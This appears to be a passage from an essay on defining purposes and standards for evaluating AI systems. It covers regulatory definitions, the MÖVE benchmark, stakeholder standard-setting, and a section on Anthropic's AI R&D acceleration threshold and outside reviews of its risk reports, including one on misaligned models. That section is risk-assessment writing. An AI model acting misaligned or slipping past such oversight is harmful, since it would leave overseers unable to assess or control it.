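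*CIRCLE* (Schwartz, Westling and colleagues, 2026) applies a six-stage framework, which begins with context specification, to a similar concern in a school. School leaders, educators and communities worry that teachers and students will over-rely on a classroom chatbot, which the evaluators define as deferring their own judgement to it. The evaluators then observe how often a teacher reviews AI-generated quizzes to see whether they cover the required learning outcomes. These reviews are easy to count, but the measure has a weakness similar to the override rate's, since a teacher who glances at every quiz for five seconds would score perfectly.

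Both examples are illustrations. Holmes and colleagues call theirs hypothetical and say that it can't replace observations of a real organisation, with its politics and history. As of December 2026, there appears to be no published test of whether organisations that write a context brief make better decisions. The case for the procedure is that it is sensible and fairly cheap compared with a bad purchase.

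The rail example also has gaps that a real team should avoid. *Real-World AI Evaluation* (Schwartz and Waters, 2026) lists the same four concerns, nearly word for word, as questions that decision-makers in general might ask. So the example doesn't show that asking a rail operator's staff reveals anything a checklist would miss. The most local item, a worry that the tool's selection criteria don't match the skills a controller needs to manage disruption, could only come from someone who knows the job. Applicants are on a longer list of stakeholders but not in the sample brief, and the interviews are only with recruiters, hiring managers and senior leaders.

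The sample brief also lacks something more basic, a line saying what would make a shortlist successful. An earlier sketch of context specification in *Reality Check* (Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) begins with evaluators and stakeholders agreeing on the problem and on what they want to improve. For the rail operator, a purpose might be "to produce a shortlist of ten that includes at least four of the five applicants whom experienced controllers would rate highest for managing disruption". The operator may want a different purpose, but this one is specific enough that the tool could fail to meet it.

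### How the EU and the FDA define the same step

Regulators also require someone to write down what a system is for. The EU's AI Act uses the term *intended purpose*, which means the use the provider intends for a system, including the specific context and conditions. The provider is, roughly, the organisation that develops the system or sells it under its own name. The provider's statements in the instructions, the sales and promotional material, and the technical documentation determine the intended purpose.

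Including the sales material matters because vendors have a reason to describe a product broadly to buyers and narrowly to regulators. If the rail operator's vendor advertised that its tool "finds your best controllers", it couldn't rely on a sentence in the manual saying that the tool only sorts files. The intended purpose helps determine which rules apply, since the Act classes tools that filter job applications as high-risk. It also affects what those rules require, such as how accurate the system must be. Providers of high-risk systems must also consider "reasonably foreseeable misuse", so a narrow statement of purpose doesn't excuse them from considering how people will actually use the system.

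The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) uses the term *context of use*, with a narrower meaning than it has elsewhere in this discussion. It refers to the specific role and scope of an AI model in answering one question, and leaves out much about the users and their circumstances. The term is central to FDA's *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025), which covers AI that produces evidence about whether drugs are safe, effective and well made. A company that follows the guidance would take seven steps:

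1. Define the question that the model will help to answer.
2. Define the model's context of use.
3. Assess the risk of using the model in that way.
4. Plan how to show that the model's output is credible for that use.
5. Carry out the plan.
6. Document the results and discuss any departures from the plan.
7. Decide whether the model is adequate for the context of use.

In one of the guidance's two hypothetical examples, a drug can cause a life-threatening reaction, and in earlier trials every participant stayed in hospital for 24 hours after a dose. The company now wants to send low-risk participants home. The question is which participants are low-risk, and the context of use is that a model alone will decide, using lab values and other information collected at the start. Model risk depends on how much the model influences the decision and how bad a wrong decision would be. Both are high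 here, so the model risk is high.

The other example is a factory that fills vials with an injectable drug. A model analyzes images of every vial to check that it contains the right volume. A wrong volume would also be serious, but the manufacturer independently measures a sample from each batch, so FDA rates the model's influence as low and the overall risk as medium. The company needs less evidence about the model than it would if the model were the only check. This is reasonable as long as the second check works. The hospital's temporary doctor was also a second check but missed many bad drafts, so a form that recorded only "a doctor reviews each letter" would have understated the model's influence.

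The FDA ends both examples at the third step because the right evidence depends on the details of each project. It says that high-risk models should meet stricter criteria but doesn't give numbers. In *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation*, El Filali and Bedar (2026) find the same pattern in the AI Act and conclude that regulators explain why evaluation is necessary but leave the method to industry.

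The guidance still seems to be a draft. IntuitionLabs' *FDA AI Credibility Framework* (2026), a vendor's article last updated on 18 October, describes it as nonbinding and not for implementation. In January, FDA and the European Medicines Agency issued ten joint principles for AI in drug development, according to Al-Faruque (2026) in *EMA, FDA issue joint AI guiding principles for drug developers*. But Bilodeau (2026), in *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?*, reported that by July high-level turnover had made it uncertain how fast FDA's AI strategy would move. For readers looking for a final version, FDA (2026) now lists its AI guidance under "Super Intelligence", the term federal agencies have used instead of AI since an executive order.

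The EU and FDA versions differ mainly in who writes the statement and how much it covers. Under the AI Act, the provider writes one statement for the whole product, whoever buys it. Under FDA's framework, the company developing the drug writes one for each question, and FDA strongly encourages it to discuss the risk and the plan before gathering the evidence. This makes it harder to adjust the purpose to fit the results. Writing a context brief also involves asking the people who will use the system, or are affected by its decisions, what they need from it, which neither definition requires. A buyer in the EU could start with the provider's intended purpose and then write a brief to see whether its own use fits.

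### A benchmark designed around its users' decisions

A benchmark's makers can also start from the decisions that people will base on it. Bundesdruckerei, the state-owned company that prints Germany's passports, built MÖVE, a benchmark for public authorities. In *MÖVE* (Dalerci, Michael and colleagues, 2026), the company's researchers explain that authorities often choose language models because of media coverage, or because they assume that a German model must be best at German. Existing benchmarks were little help because most were in English, and translating a question about US civics doesn't make it relevant to a German civil servant.

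Dalerci and colleagues identified four groups of users and designed the benchmark for the decisions each group makes.

| Group | What it has to decide | What MÖVE offers it |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders of ministries and other public bodies | Which models to adopt, and how to justify the choice | Overall comparisons by use case, including trade-offs between performance and governance |
| Specialist staff | Which model to use for a particular task | Rankings by task, and a measure of how often models make things up |
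| IT departments and security-critical institutions | Whether a model meets legal and security requirements | Details of each model's documentation, licence and origin |
| Civil society | How to scrutinise the government's use of AI | Public results and methods, and a way to send feedback |

The team held feedback sessions with ministries and other public institutions, and talked to practitioners at more than twenty events. It revised the criteria, structure and reporting as a result, but Dalerci and colleagues don't say which group's comments led to which changes. They also don't mention sessions with members of the public, so the fourth group's needs may be partly guesswork.

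The intended users' influence on the tests is easier to see. Civil servants usually work from documents they are given, so Dalerci and colleagues worry more about a model adding claims those documents don't support than about errors in general knowledge. Because public bodies have to justify what they buy, the benchmark includes 21 questions about how openly each developer documents its model. Other tests cover energy use, the positions of German political parties, and the values of the German constitution.

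Dalerci and colleagues tested 39 models, and none was best on every criterion. The top model differed from task to task, and a model's size predicted its quality poorly. A ministry that wants summaries may therefore need a different model from one that wants answers to legal questions. A single overall ranking would have hidden this difference.

MÖVE's results still don't show whether a ministry's own system is adequate. MÖVE tests models on fixed prompts, but the ministry will use an application with its own documents, and its staff will check the output in their own way. Some of the most relevant test sets are also small, because good examples from public administration are expensive to make. The team wrote 40 summaries and 72 question-and-answer pairs by hand. So MÖVE is better suited to choosing which models to try than to approving one for use.

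### Systems sold without a fixed purpose

A general-purpose chatbot can write a poem, check a contract and discuss a rash, so its maker can't list every purpose in advance. One response is to measure general ability instead. Raji and colleagues published a well-known criticism of this approach in 2021. Dalerci and colleagues summarise it as an objection to researchers using somewhat arbitrary sets of tasks as evidence of progress in something as broad as language understanding. Adding tasks doesn't solve this, because somebody still chooses them and decides how much each one counts. A "general" score is therefore an average over the purposes the test's makers thought of, with weights that aren't matched to any particular user's needs.

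Raji and colleagues had much weaker systems in mind than today's. A defender of general scores could argue that a model that does well on hundreds of varied tasks will probably do well on the next one. This is a fair reason to start with the top-ranked models, but it isn't enough to justify deploying one, as Epoch's own test of such models suggests.

A more practical option is to *list the main uses* and evaluate each of them. MÖVE does this with summaries, answers to questions and lists of topics. The number of tests grows quickly, because adequacy also depends on users and circumstances. Ten uses, three kinds of user and two languages make 60 combinations. Grading 299 outputs for each, as in the hospital's test of its letters, would require almost 18,000 grades. Evaluators will usually have to test the riskiest combinations thoroughly and the rest lightly. They will also miss any use missing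 from the list.

Evaluators can also *sample real usage* by grading conversations taken at random from the system's logs. This shows what people ask and how often they ask it. But the system must already be in use, and the evaluator needs permission to read conversations that may be private. Random samples also miss rare uses, including dangerous ones. If one conversation in 10,000 is about a medical emergency, a sample of 2,000 has about an 82% chance of containing none (0.9999²⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.82). Evaluators can search for such cases and sample them separately, but only if they know what to look for.

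Logs also leave out much of what an evaluator needs. Schwartz and Waters note that logs can show how often people sign in, but rarely how a tool fits into someone's work or when they give up on it. They propose instead a programme called FRAME, which would pay large panels of people to work through realistic tasks and report what happened. It would record whether participants used the AI, ignored it, overrode it or went back to their old method. This avoids reading private conversations, but because the organisers choose the tasks, the results would reveal less about what people would have used the system for.

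The remaining option is to *test one deployment at a time*. *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026), from Singapore's AI safety institute (Singapore AISI), shows why such a test is easier to define. When a general-purpose model makes things up, the result might be a false historical fact. A customer-service chatbot might invent a refund policy, and an agent that can act for the company might pay the wrong refund. Once the deployment is known, an evaluator can say which failures matter and write test cases for them. Singapore AISI advises testers to access the system as its users do, with the same tools, filters and memory, but to disconnect it from live services so that a test doesn't pay a real refund.

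This gives the most direct evidence but leaves the least for others to reuse. Singapore AISI acknowledges that results from different deployments are hard to compare. Each test also needs people who know the field, and someone has to keep monitoring the system afterwards because its connections and users change. Schwartz and colleagues say that fuller trials with real participants are slower than automated tests, and that many teams couldn't run them alone.

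The options work best together. A company that develops a general-purpose model can list its main uses, sample its logs, and publish the results for each use separately. A hospital or rail operator can then use those results to shortlist models, and spend its own money on testing the one deployment it is responsible for. The FDA is looking for another way to regulate such systems in medicine, and has asked for comments on a "competency-based" approach to medical devices that use generative AI, according to RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*.

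### How a written purpose can go wrong

Some purposes are so vague that almost any system would meet them. The rail operator's vendor markets its tool as improving speed and consistency in shortlisting. Almost any software is faster than a person reading hundreds of applications, and a tool that always rejected the best applicants would be consistent. A good check is to ask the people who wrote the purpose to describe a realistic test result that would make them reject the system. If they can't, or if they each describe something different, they need to rewrite it. Words such as "support", "enhance" and "assist" are often a sign of this problem, because they don't specify what would be better or by how much.

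Other purposes start out clear, but someone narrows them until the system passes. Suppose the hospital tests 1,000 letters and finds 40 with a mistake in the medicines, so 96% are right and the model misses the 99% target. Someone notices that 35 of those 40 letters are for the 300 patients who take more than eight medicines. Without those patients, 5 of the remaining 700 letters have a mistake, and 99.3% are right. The project team changes the purpose to "letters for patients with up to eight medicines" and reports success.

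Settling for a less ambitious purpose, as Parker recommends, can be a sound decision, because the hospital still gets 700 good letters. But it then has to make sure that doctors write the other 300 without the model. Those 300 include many of the letters where a mistake could do the most harm. The hospital should also test the model for the narrower purpose on new letters, because a team that divides up the old ones in enough ways will eventually find a group in which the model did well by luck.

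The signs that a purpose has been narrowed illegitimately are that it changed after the results came in, that the excluded cases are the difficult ones, and that nothing stops staff from using the system for those cases anyway. Dating each version of the purpose reveals the first sign, as does documenting departures from the plan, which is one of FDA's steps. Reporting the share of real cases that the purpose covers, here 70%, helps reveal the second.

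Finally, people may use the system in a way that nobody wrote down. This may be happening in the rail example. The intended use is to rank applicants before interviews and to support the recruiters who screen them, but according to the sample brief, staff also consult the chatbot during hiring meetings. If those meetings decide whom to hire, the chatbot influences a later and more important decision than the one the evaluators set out to test. Even a very good result for the ranking would be little evidence of how well the chatbot supports that decision.

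Evaluators can check the logs for signs that people are using the system in ways the brief doesn't describe. These signs might include requests that match none of the listed uses, activity at a stage of the work when the system should be idle, or overrides that fall to almost nothing although the tool hasn't improved. Some uses don't appear in the logs, such as a manager reading a printed summary aloud, so evaluators should also visit and watch people work. When they find a new use, the organisation can keep the brief accurate by stopping that use, or by adding it to the brief and testing it.

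## Deciding whose standards apply

The hospital's manager would accept 99% of letters being right, while the family doctor may want 99.9%. Even a careful context brief wouldn't settle that disagreement. Somebody has to decide whose standard the evaluation applies, and should be able to explain the choice to the people who wanted a different one.

### Seven candidates and four grounds

At least seven kinds of people or bodies can claim the right to set the standard. They base their claims on expertise, being affected, bearing responsibility or legal authority, and most can appeal to more than one of these.

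| Candidate | Main grounds | Reason for caution |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Expertise about the system, responsibility for its design | Earns more if the pass mark is low |
| Buyer | Responsibility for how staff use the system | May pay for few of the mistakes |
| User | Expertise in the work, affected every day | May prefer a quick tool to an accurate one |
| Domain expert | Expertise in what mistakes lead to | Can't say how much other people should mind them |
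| People affected who never use the system | Bear its mistakes, often without having agreed to it | Usually see only their own case |
| Regulator | Legal authority | Can act only where the law gives it power |
| Public | Affected as citizens and taxpayers, source of legal authority | Mostly know little about any one system |

The argument for *expertise* is that a standard set without it can miss the most serious mistakes. A pharmacist knows that ten times the right dose of a blood thinner can kill, while an outdated brand name for the right drug is nearly harmless. Someone without that knowledge might count each as one mistake and call them equally bad.

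But being an expert on the consequences of a choice doesn't make someone an expert on how to weigh them. Suppose software reads the breast scans of 1,000 women, eight of whom have cancer. On one setting it finds six of the cancers and wrongly recalls 40 healthy women. On another it finds seven and wrongly recalls 100. A radiologist can establish these numbers and explain what a recall involves. But whether finding one more cancer is worth 60 more false alarms depends on how much women mind a missed cancer compared with a false alarm, and a radiologist has no special authority on that.

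*Being affected* by a system gives people a claim because they suffer from its mistakes, often without having agreed to its use. They may also be the only ones who notice the mistakes. If the rail operator's tool rejects an excellent applicant, someone else fills the job and the operator never finds out. But being affected doesn't always give people a say over the whole standard. Software that selects tax returns for investigation affects tax cheats most, and they want it to fail. They have a strong claim to a fair hearing, but not to a say in how many cheats the software should catch.

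The case for *responsibility* is partly about fairness. A doctor who has to answer for every letter should be able to reject a system that writes bad ones. People who will get the blame also have a reason to look for problems early. This incentive works badly when those responsible would pay for only part of the harm. Suppose extra checks would cost the hospital £200,000 a year and prevent £500,000 of harm to patients. If few patients sue and the hospital expects to pay only £50,000 in compensation, a manager who looks only at the budget will refuse the checks.

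*Legal authority* has the advantage that one rule applies to everyone, and people who dislike it can go to court or vote for a different government. A private evaluator's standard offers neither remedy. However, often no law sets a standard. NTIA's *Purpose of Evaluation* (2024), from the US agency that advises the president on telecommunications policy, warns that technical standards may not be ready when evaluations are needed. Evaluators then have to earn trust through their own criteria and methods.

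The law may give a regulator clear powers without setting a pass mark. The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to evaluate systemic risks, but EU law also requires the regulator's demands to be proportionate. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (Mougan, Morlock and colleagues, 2026) explains that a required evaluation must reveal something useful about the risk, must have no equally informative but less burdensome alternative, and must not impose a burden that clearly outweighs its benefit.

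Mougan and colleagues apply this to the risk that an attacker uses a model to find unknown flaws in software. A cheap test points the model to the code that contains a planted flaw. It is reassuring if the model still misses the flaw, but finding it is only weak evidence of risk, because real attackers get no such help. A much more expensive test is realistic and covers many more flaws. The regulator could require the cheap test first, and the expensive one only if there were signs of higher risk. But Mougan and colleagues say that deciding how much burden more certainty is worth remains a "normative judgment" that science can inform.

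So each ground usually gives someone authority over only part of a standard. Pharmacists can say what a mistake leads to, and patients can say how much they mind it. The doctor who signs the letters has a good claim to a veto, and the law sets a minimum. It is a problem when someone with a good claim to decide one part also decides the rest, as when a buyer decides how much risk strangers should run.

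### What programme evaluators argued about

Programme evaluators, who judge things such as school reforms and public health schemes, faced this problem decades before AI evaluators did. When the US government began to fund large education programmes in the 1960s, evaluators commonly checked whether a programme had met its stated objectives, which let its designers choose the standard for their own work.

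Michael Scriven argued in *The Methodology of Evaluation* (1967) that it hardly matters whether a programme achieves its goals if the goals aren't worth achieving. He later proposed "goal-free" evaluation, in which the evaluator avoids learning the official goals, looks for everything the programme does, and compares that with what people need. The model is product testing, in which a consumer magazine judges a washing machine without asking the manufacturer what it was meant to do. The magazine reaches a verdict rather than just reporting that opinions differ, and Scriven thought that evaluators who won't reach a verdict are avoiding their job.

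An evaluator who followed Scriven would ignore the hiring tool vendor's promise of speed and consistency. They would find out what the railway needs its controllers to do, and check whether the applicants the tool ranks highly can do it. They would also look for side effects, such as good applicants giving up halfway through.

Robert Stake's 1973 paper *Program Evaluation, Particularly Responsive Evaluation* takes a different approach. Stake calls an evaluation responsive if it concentrates more on what happens in a programme than on what its designers intended, responds to what its audiences want to know, and reports success and failure from the different value perspectives of the people involved. Stake was willing to give up some precision in measurement to make the findings more useful to those people. In the rail example, the evaluator would spend weeks watching recruiters work. The evaluator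 might report that the tool succeeds by the standard of recruiters, who finish earlier, and fails by the standard of experienced controllers, who have to train the people it selects.

This is a good way to discover standards that nobody has written down. But the operator now has two verdicts and still has to decide whether to keep the tool. Egon Guba and Yvonna Lincoln tried to address such disagreements in *Fourth Generation Evaluation* (1989). They complained that earlier evaluators, whether they measured, described or judged, had given too much power to the managers who hired them. In their method, the evaluator collects each group's *claims* (things in a programme's favour), *concerns* (things against it) and *issues* (things on which reasonable people disagree). The evaluator then shares each group's views with the others so that everyone can respond and revise, and the groups negotiate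 over the remaining disagreements.

Guba and Lincoln include a programme's "victims" among the stakeholders, so rejected applicants would have a place in the negotiation, though they may not have much power in it. An applicant who hopes to apply again next year has good reason not to annoy the railway, and an agreement between unequal parties can simply reflect which one was stronger. Inviting people whose views can't change anything would be even worse.

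Michael Quinn Patton worried that many evaluation reports have no effect. *Utilization-Focused Evaluation* (1978) draws on a study of twenty federal health evaluations, in which researchers interviewed the evaluators and the officials who might have used the results. When an evaluation had influence, the interviewees often credited a particular person who cared about the findings. Patton therefore advises evaluators to identify the intended users first and design everything around their intended use.

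The interviews are evidence about what gets an evaluation used, but they don't establish whose standard is right. An evaluation intended for the manager who bought the hiring tool could be influential and one-sided. However, an evaluation can inform one person's decision while applying another's standard. For example, the head of recruitment could be the intended user of an evaluation that applies the controllers' standard, and would then get a useful answer to a question the vendor might have preferred to avoid.

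Scriven's argument is also partly right. The designers' goals bind nobody else, and evaluators should be willing to say that a system fails. But knowing what people need doesn't settle how much each need should count. The railway needs safe controllers, applicants need a fair chance, and recruiters need to finish work at a reasonable hour. An evaluator who decides how much of one to sacrifice for another is setting the standard, and needs to justify doing so, like anyone else.

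### Does anything go?

Whether a system is adequate depends on whose standard applies, but whether it meets a given standard is not a matter of opinion. A child who is 115 cm tall is tall enough for a fairground ride with a minimum of 110 cm and too short for one with a minimum of 120 cm. Both are facts, whether or not the child agrees. Similarly, a system that gets 99.5% of letters right passes the manager's standard and fails the family doctor's, and a manager who claimed that 98% was enough to meet a 99% pass mark would be wrong.

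People can also be wrong about their own standards. The manager may have chosen 99% because they believed that family doctors check every letter against their own records. If the doctors don't, the manager has a reason to raise the pass mark without any change in values. Many arguments about standards are about facts like this one, and evidence can settle them.

Some limits apply whatever the standard-setter prefers. Where the law sets a minimum for the same metric, the pass mark is

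$$t = \max(t_G,\ t_{\text{law}})$$

with $t_G$ for the standard-setter's own pass mark. A buyer can be stricter than the law but not more lenient. Many legal minimums are prohibitions instead of numbers, and they differ from one field to another. What counts as problematic discrimination, NTIA notes, depends on the relevant law and norms in housing, employment or finance. The rail operator can't adopt a standard that lets the tool mark down women, however satisfied its recruiters are.

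Laws differ between countries and can be unjust, so they can't be the only limit. A rights-based minimum protects certain interests of each person even if other people would gain from ignoring them. For example, a school shouldn't accept a chatbot that encourages one pupil to self-harm, even if it raises everyone else's marks. People disagree about which rights exist and how far they extend, and no definition of adequacy will end that disagreement. But anyone who defends a standard that would accept this chatbot owes the pupil a reason beyond the fact that it is their standard.

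Guba and Lincoln hold a much stronger relativism, in which truth itself is a matter of agreement among informed people, not of matching an independent reality. The idea of adequacy for a purpose doesn't require this view. If everyone at the hospital agreed that a letter listing double the right dose was correct, the patient would still get double the dose. Stakeholders can negotiate how many such letters to tolerate, but their agreement doesn't change how many there are.

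### Who chooses the choosers?

Suppose the hospital lets a panel of patients set the pass mark. Somebody had to choose the panel, and somebody had to choose that person. Letting everyone affected decide helps less than it seems to, because who is affected by a decision depends on what the decision is, which can depend on who makes it. The political philosopher Robert Goodin pointed this out in *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007). Patients in the next town, for example, are affected only if the hospital decides to extend the system to them. To avoid leaving out anyone affected, one would have to include everyone whom any possible decision might affect, which for a widely used AI system is close to everyone.

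A standard can usually be justified without ending the regress, because the people who set it need to be accountable, not ultimate authorities. People accept a jury's verdict because the court followed a procedure that existed before the case, drew the jurors from people with no stake in it, and let both sides object. Few people reject a verdict because the jury's authority can't be traced back to someone everyone accepts. A hospital can do something similar by choosing its panel before any results arrive, excluding people who would gain from a particular verdict, and naming someone who can overturn the choice of panel.

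The regress matters only when plausible standard-setters would reach different verdicts, and often they would agree. For example, when a temporary doctor checks the drafts, 96% of letters are right, and the arrangement fails by both the manager's standard and the family doctor's.

This reply is weakest where there is no established institution to appeal to. Two recent examples are benchmarks used worldwide and companies that set the danger level for their own models.

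### "Whose Facts Count?"

Zahra, Sk. and Chung (2026), in *Whose Facts Count?*, audited two well-known ways of comparing language models. OpenAI's SimpleQA consists of 4,326 short factual questions, each with what OpenAI calls a single, indisputable answer. On Chatbot Arena, people read answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The audit covered every SimpleQA question and 600 conversations sampled from a public dataset connected with Arena.

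SimpleQA has 128 questions about Colombia, and 117 of them ask when a municipality was founded. Zahra and colleagues traced these 117 to a single contributor. Those questions make up 2.7% of the benchmark, so one person's interest in founding dates has more weight in it than many countries have. Without the Colombian questions, only 5.4% of the benchmark concerns the Global South, roughly the poorer countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America.

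In the Arena sample, 76.3% of conversations were in English, the language of an estimated 25.9% of internet users. Arabic, Hindi and Indonesian appeared once each. Zahra and colleagues conclude that Arena ranks models by the preferences of English-speaking early adopters. The gap is large enough to make this a real concern, but they measured the language of the prompts, not who voted, and many people whose first language is Hindi write to chatbots in English. The dataset also dates from 2023, and they accept that newer data would be better.

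They also scored each question on a rubric with six dimensions drawn from *culturally responsive evaluation*, a branch of programme evaluation concerned with whose knowledge and values an evaluation represents. A question can get up to two points on each dimension, and a higher total is worse. It gets points if, for example, it can be answered only from written archives. SimpleQA's questions averaged 1.78 out of 12. For comparison, the team wrote 50 questions about subjects such as oral traditions and non-Western mathematics, and these averaged 0.64.

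This comparison is weaker than it looks. Every SimpleQA question got one point for relying on English-language sources, and every comparison question got none. Without that dimension, the averages are 0.78 and 0.64. All 600 Arena prompts also got one point, although the dataset labels nearly a quarter of them as something other than English. The rubric gives one point when sources are mainly English but alternatives exist, so these scores don't support the paper's stronger claim that every question requires English-language verification. On two of the other dimensions, the two human raters agreed less often than expected by chance, even after discussing their differences.

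The audit leads to six principles, which don't all depend on the rubric:

1. *Context primacy*: criteria should reflect the communities that the system will serve and the settings where they will use it.
2. *Epistemological pluralism*: a benchmark should recognise several valid forms of knowledge, including oral tradition and contested history, or say openly that it doesn't.
3. *Stakeholder participation*: communities that a system affects should help to define the criteria.
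4. *Transparent documentation*: evaluators should disclose how they chose topics, source languages, correct answers and raters.
5. *Consequential validity*: evaluators should judge a benchmark partly by what happens when people act on its scores.
6. *Longitudinal and situated assessment*: evaluators should test systems over time and in the places where people use them.

The Colombian questions alone justify the demand for documentation, because a count of countries would have hidden the problem. Context primacy is close to Parker's view. An education ministry in Kenya that wants a teaching assistant has little reason to trust a score on questions chosen partly because two OpenAI models did poorly on them. Pluralism needs more care because it doesn't suit every question. A town's official founding date leaves out the people who lived there earlier, so a history teacher may want a model that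 knows both accounts, but a pharmacist who asks for a drug's maximum dose wants one answer.

Zahra and colleagues set the standards for their own audit. They derived the rubric from published theory before looking at the questions, one of them and an assistant did the human rating, and the team wrote the comparison questions. They don't report asking any of the communities they are concerned about. They do describe their own backgrounds, in Bangladesh and Taiwan, and say that a different rubric would have produced different findings. This disclosure is a reasonable response to the regress, because readers can see whose standard it is and apply another.

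### A developer that sets its own danger level

Companies that build the most capable models publish *thresholds*, levels of capability at which they promise to take further precautions. One threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) concerns AI that speeds up AI development, which could make every other risk arrive sooner. The company considers this threshold met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if there is a "dramatic acceleration" of progress.

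Dramatic acceleration means Anthropic observes or expects progress at twice the rate it would otherwise expect, and twice the fastest sustained rate it saw before AI contributed much. It must also be plausible that automated research is a substantial cause, and that the trend will lead to further acceleration. Progress multiplies, so if the effective resources going into a model normally grow ninefold in a year, doubling the rate fits two such years into one, and the resources grow by a factor of 9 × 9 = 81.

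The threshold's exact wording matters a great deal. Anthropic later acknowledged that readers could take an earlier version, from February 2026, to mean doubling either the rate of progress or the productivity of researchers. The current version means progress. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in an informal poll in October, staff said the best internal model made them about twelve times faster at their own work. A poll by emoji is very loose evidence, but on the productivity reading, they might have far exceeded the threshold. Progress on the models themselves was only about twice as fast, since experiments still have to wait for computers and many ideas fail.

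Anthropic revised the threshold again on 8 July. It now excludes cases where AI greatly speeds up research but something else slows it down, so that overall progress stays constant. The company says the threshold should mark the start of runaway self-improvement, which steady progress is not. That reason is sensible, but the change made the threshold harder to cross, and it took effect a week before the date of the models that the next risk report would cover. The timing doesn't prove a bad motive. Anthropic's board approves such changes after consulting the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outside trustees, and no regulator has to agree.

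The public version of the August risk report said that AI was making the company's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa compares this with the private version, which gave a central estimate just below two and said that this was more likely too high than too low, but that a factor above two was plausible. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, saw the private version and calculated that one of the main indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

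METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that the models posed little catastrophic risk in July, but METR thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Both sides could accept the same estimate and still disagree, because an estimate just below two with wide uncertainty doesn't settle the question. In METR's later analysis of benchmark scores, the main estimate was 1.9, with an interval from 1.5 to 2.8, and other reasonable assumptions gave values from 1.1 to 2.9. The verdict depends on whether the company should act when a crossing is plausible or only when it is convinced. The case for acting on plausibility is strong for an early warning, which should come before the danger is more likely than not.

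Under the policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, make the final decision about whether a risk assessment is adequate. Their conclusion also affects whether an outside review is required, because the policy requires a full external review only if a report covers models that Anthropic has concluded are over the threshold and the public version leaves out a lot of important information. The trust can request a review at other times.

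Anthropic gave METR more than the policy required, including scores for unreleased models and interviews with staff, but it kept control of what the public could see. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that the company redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. Anthropic could even have vetoed publication of a separate October review of the risk from misaligned models, but Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that it made no redactions.

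The company's position soon changed. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, quotes a securities filing from the start of November in which Anthropic said it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity and hadn't seen the redacted evidence, argued that the company had already crossed it. On 10 November, in a further amendment to the filing, Anthropic said it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones.

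Anthropic's claim to set the standard rests mainly on expertise. Only its staff had all the data, and nobody else had a better definition ready. It has also published unflattering conclusions. In August it raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", as Axios reported in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, credits the company for revealing alarming things it didn't have to.

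None of this gives the company a good claim to decide how much risk everyone else should accept. It profits from continuing, and most of the people at risk have no connection with it. Anthropic comes close to conceding this in its policy, where it says the best arrangement would probably be for third parties to oversee all the leading developers and decide whether their arguments for safety are adequate.

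### What three state laws leave to the developer

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The law defines catastrophic risk roughly as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over a billion dollars of damage. But each developer decides at what threshold a model could pose such a risk, and how to test for it. In return, outsiders can read the framework, and the law protects employees who report dangers. Developers must report serious incidents to the state within 15 days, and the state's attorney general can seek fines.

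New York's RAISE Act will apply from 1 January 2027. It too requires developers with over $500 million in annual revenue to publish frameworks, but it gives them only 72 hours to report a critical incident (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, 2026). Fines reach $1 million for a first violation. A similar Illinois law, SB 315, takes effect at the same time. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), it is the first state law to require large frontier developers to have annual independent audits, starting in 2028.

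NTIA distinguishes between checking whether a developer's own claims are true and judging the system by criteria that don't depend on those claims. Checking claims is easier to enforce, because the answer is more often a plain yes or no and the law already punishes false advertising. A published framework is a set of claims, so the state laws make such checks much easier. They do less about a developer that sets a threshold so high that it can keep every promise without ever having to act.

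The Illinois audits will therefore be most useful if auditors can say whether a threshold is in the right place, as well as whether the developer respected it. It will also matter which document they read. Anthropic's policy is voluntary, so a promise in it is not automatically a legal duty, and it uses "catastrophic risk" in the ordinary sense. The company addresses SB 53's definition of the term in separate compliance documents.

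### Choosing a standard-setter

An organisation without a regulator to make the choice for it can work through six steps, shown here for the hospital's letters.

1. Write down the decision that depends on the evaluation, and name at least one person or body for each of the seven roles. If a row stays empty, explain why. The hospital would probably forget the family doctors, who never touch the system.
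2. Match each candidate's ground to the part of the standard that it supports. Pharmacists decide which mistakes are dangerous. Patients and family doctors have the best claim to say how many of those are tolerable, once they know that 2% of letters are wrong today.
3. Find the legal and rights-based minimums, and discard any proposed standard that falls below them.
4. Ask the remaining candidates for provisional pass marks and compare them with the range of results that seems likely. If everyone would reach the same verdict across that range, record this and go on with the evaluation.
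5. If they would disagree, choose the candidate with the best ground for the part in dispute, and don't let anyone who gains from a lenient verdict decide alone. Here that excludes the manager, whose budget benefits. If two candidates have equally good claims, the hospital needs a way to combine their standards.
6. Before the results arrive, publish the standard-setter's name, the ground for the choice and the best objection to it. Say who can overturn the choice and what would reopen it, such as a patient coming to serious harm because of a letter that passed.

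## Eliciting criteria from experts and users

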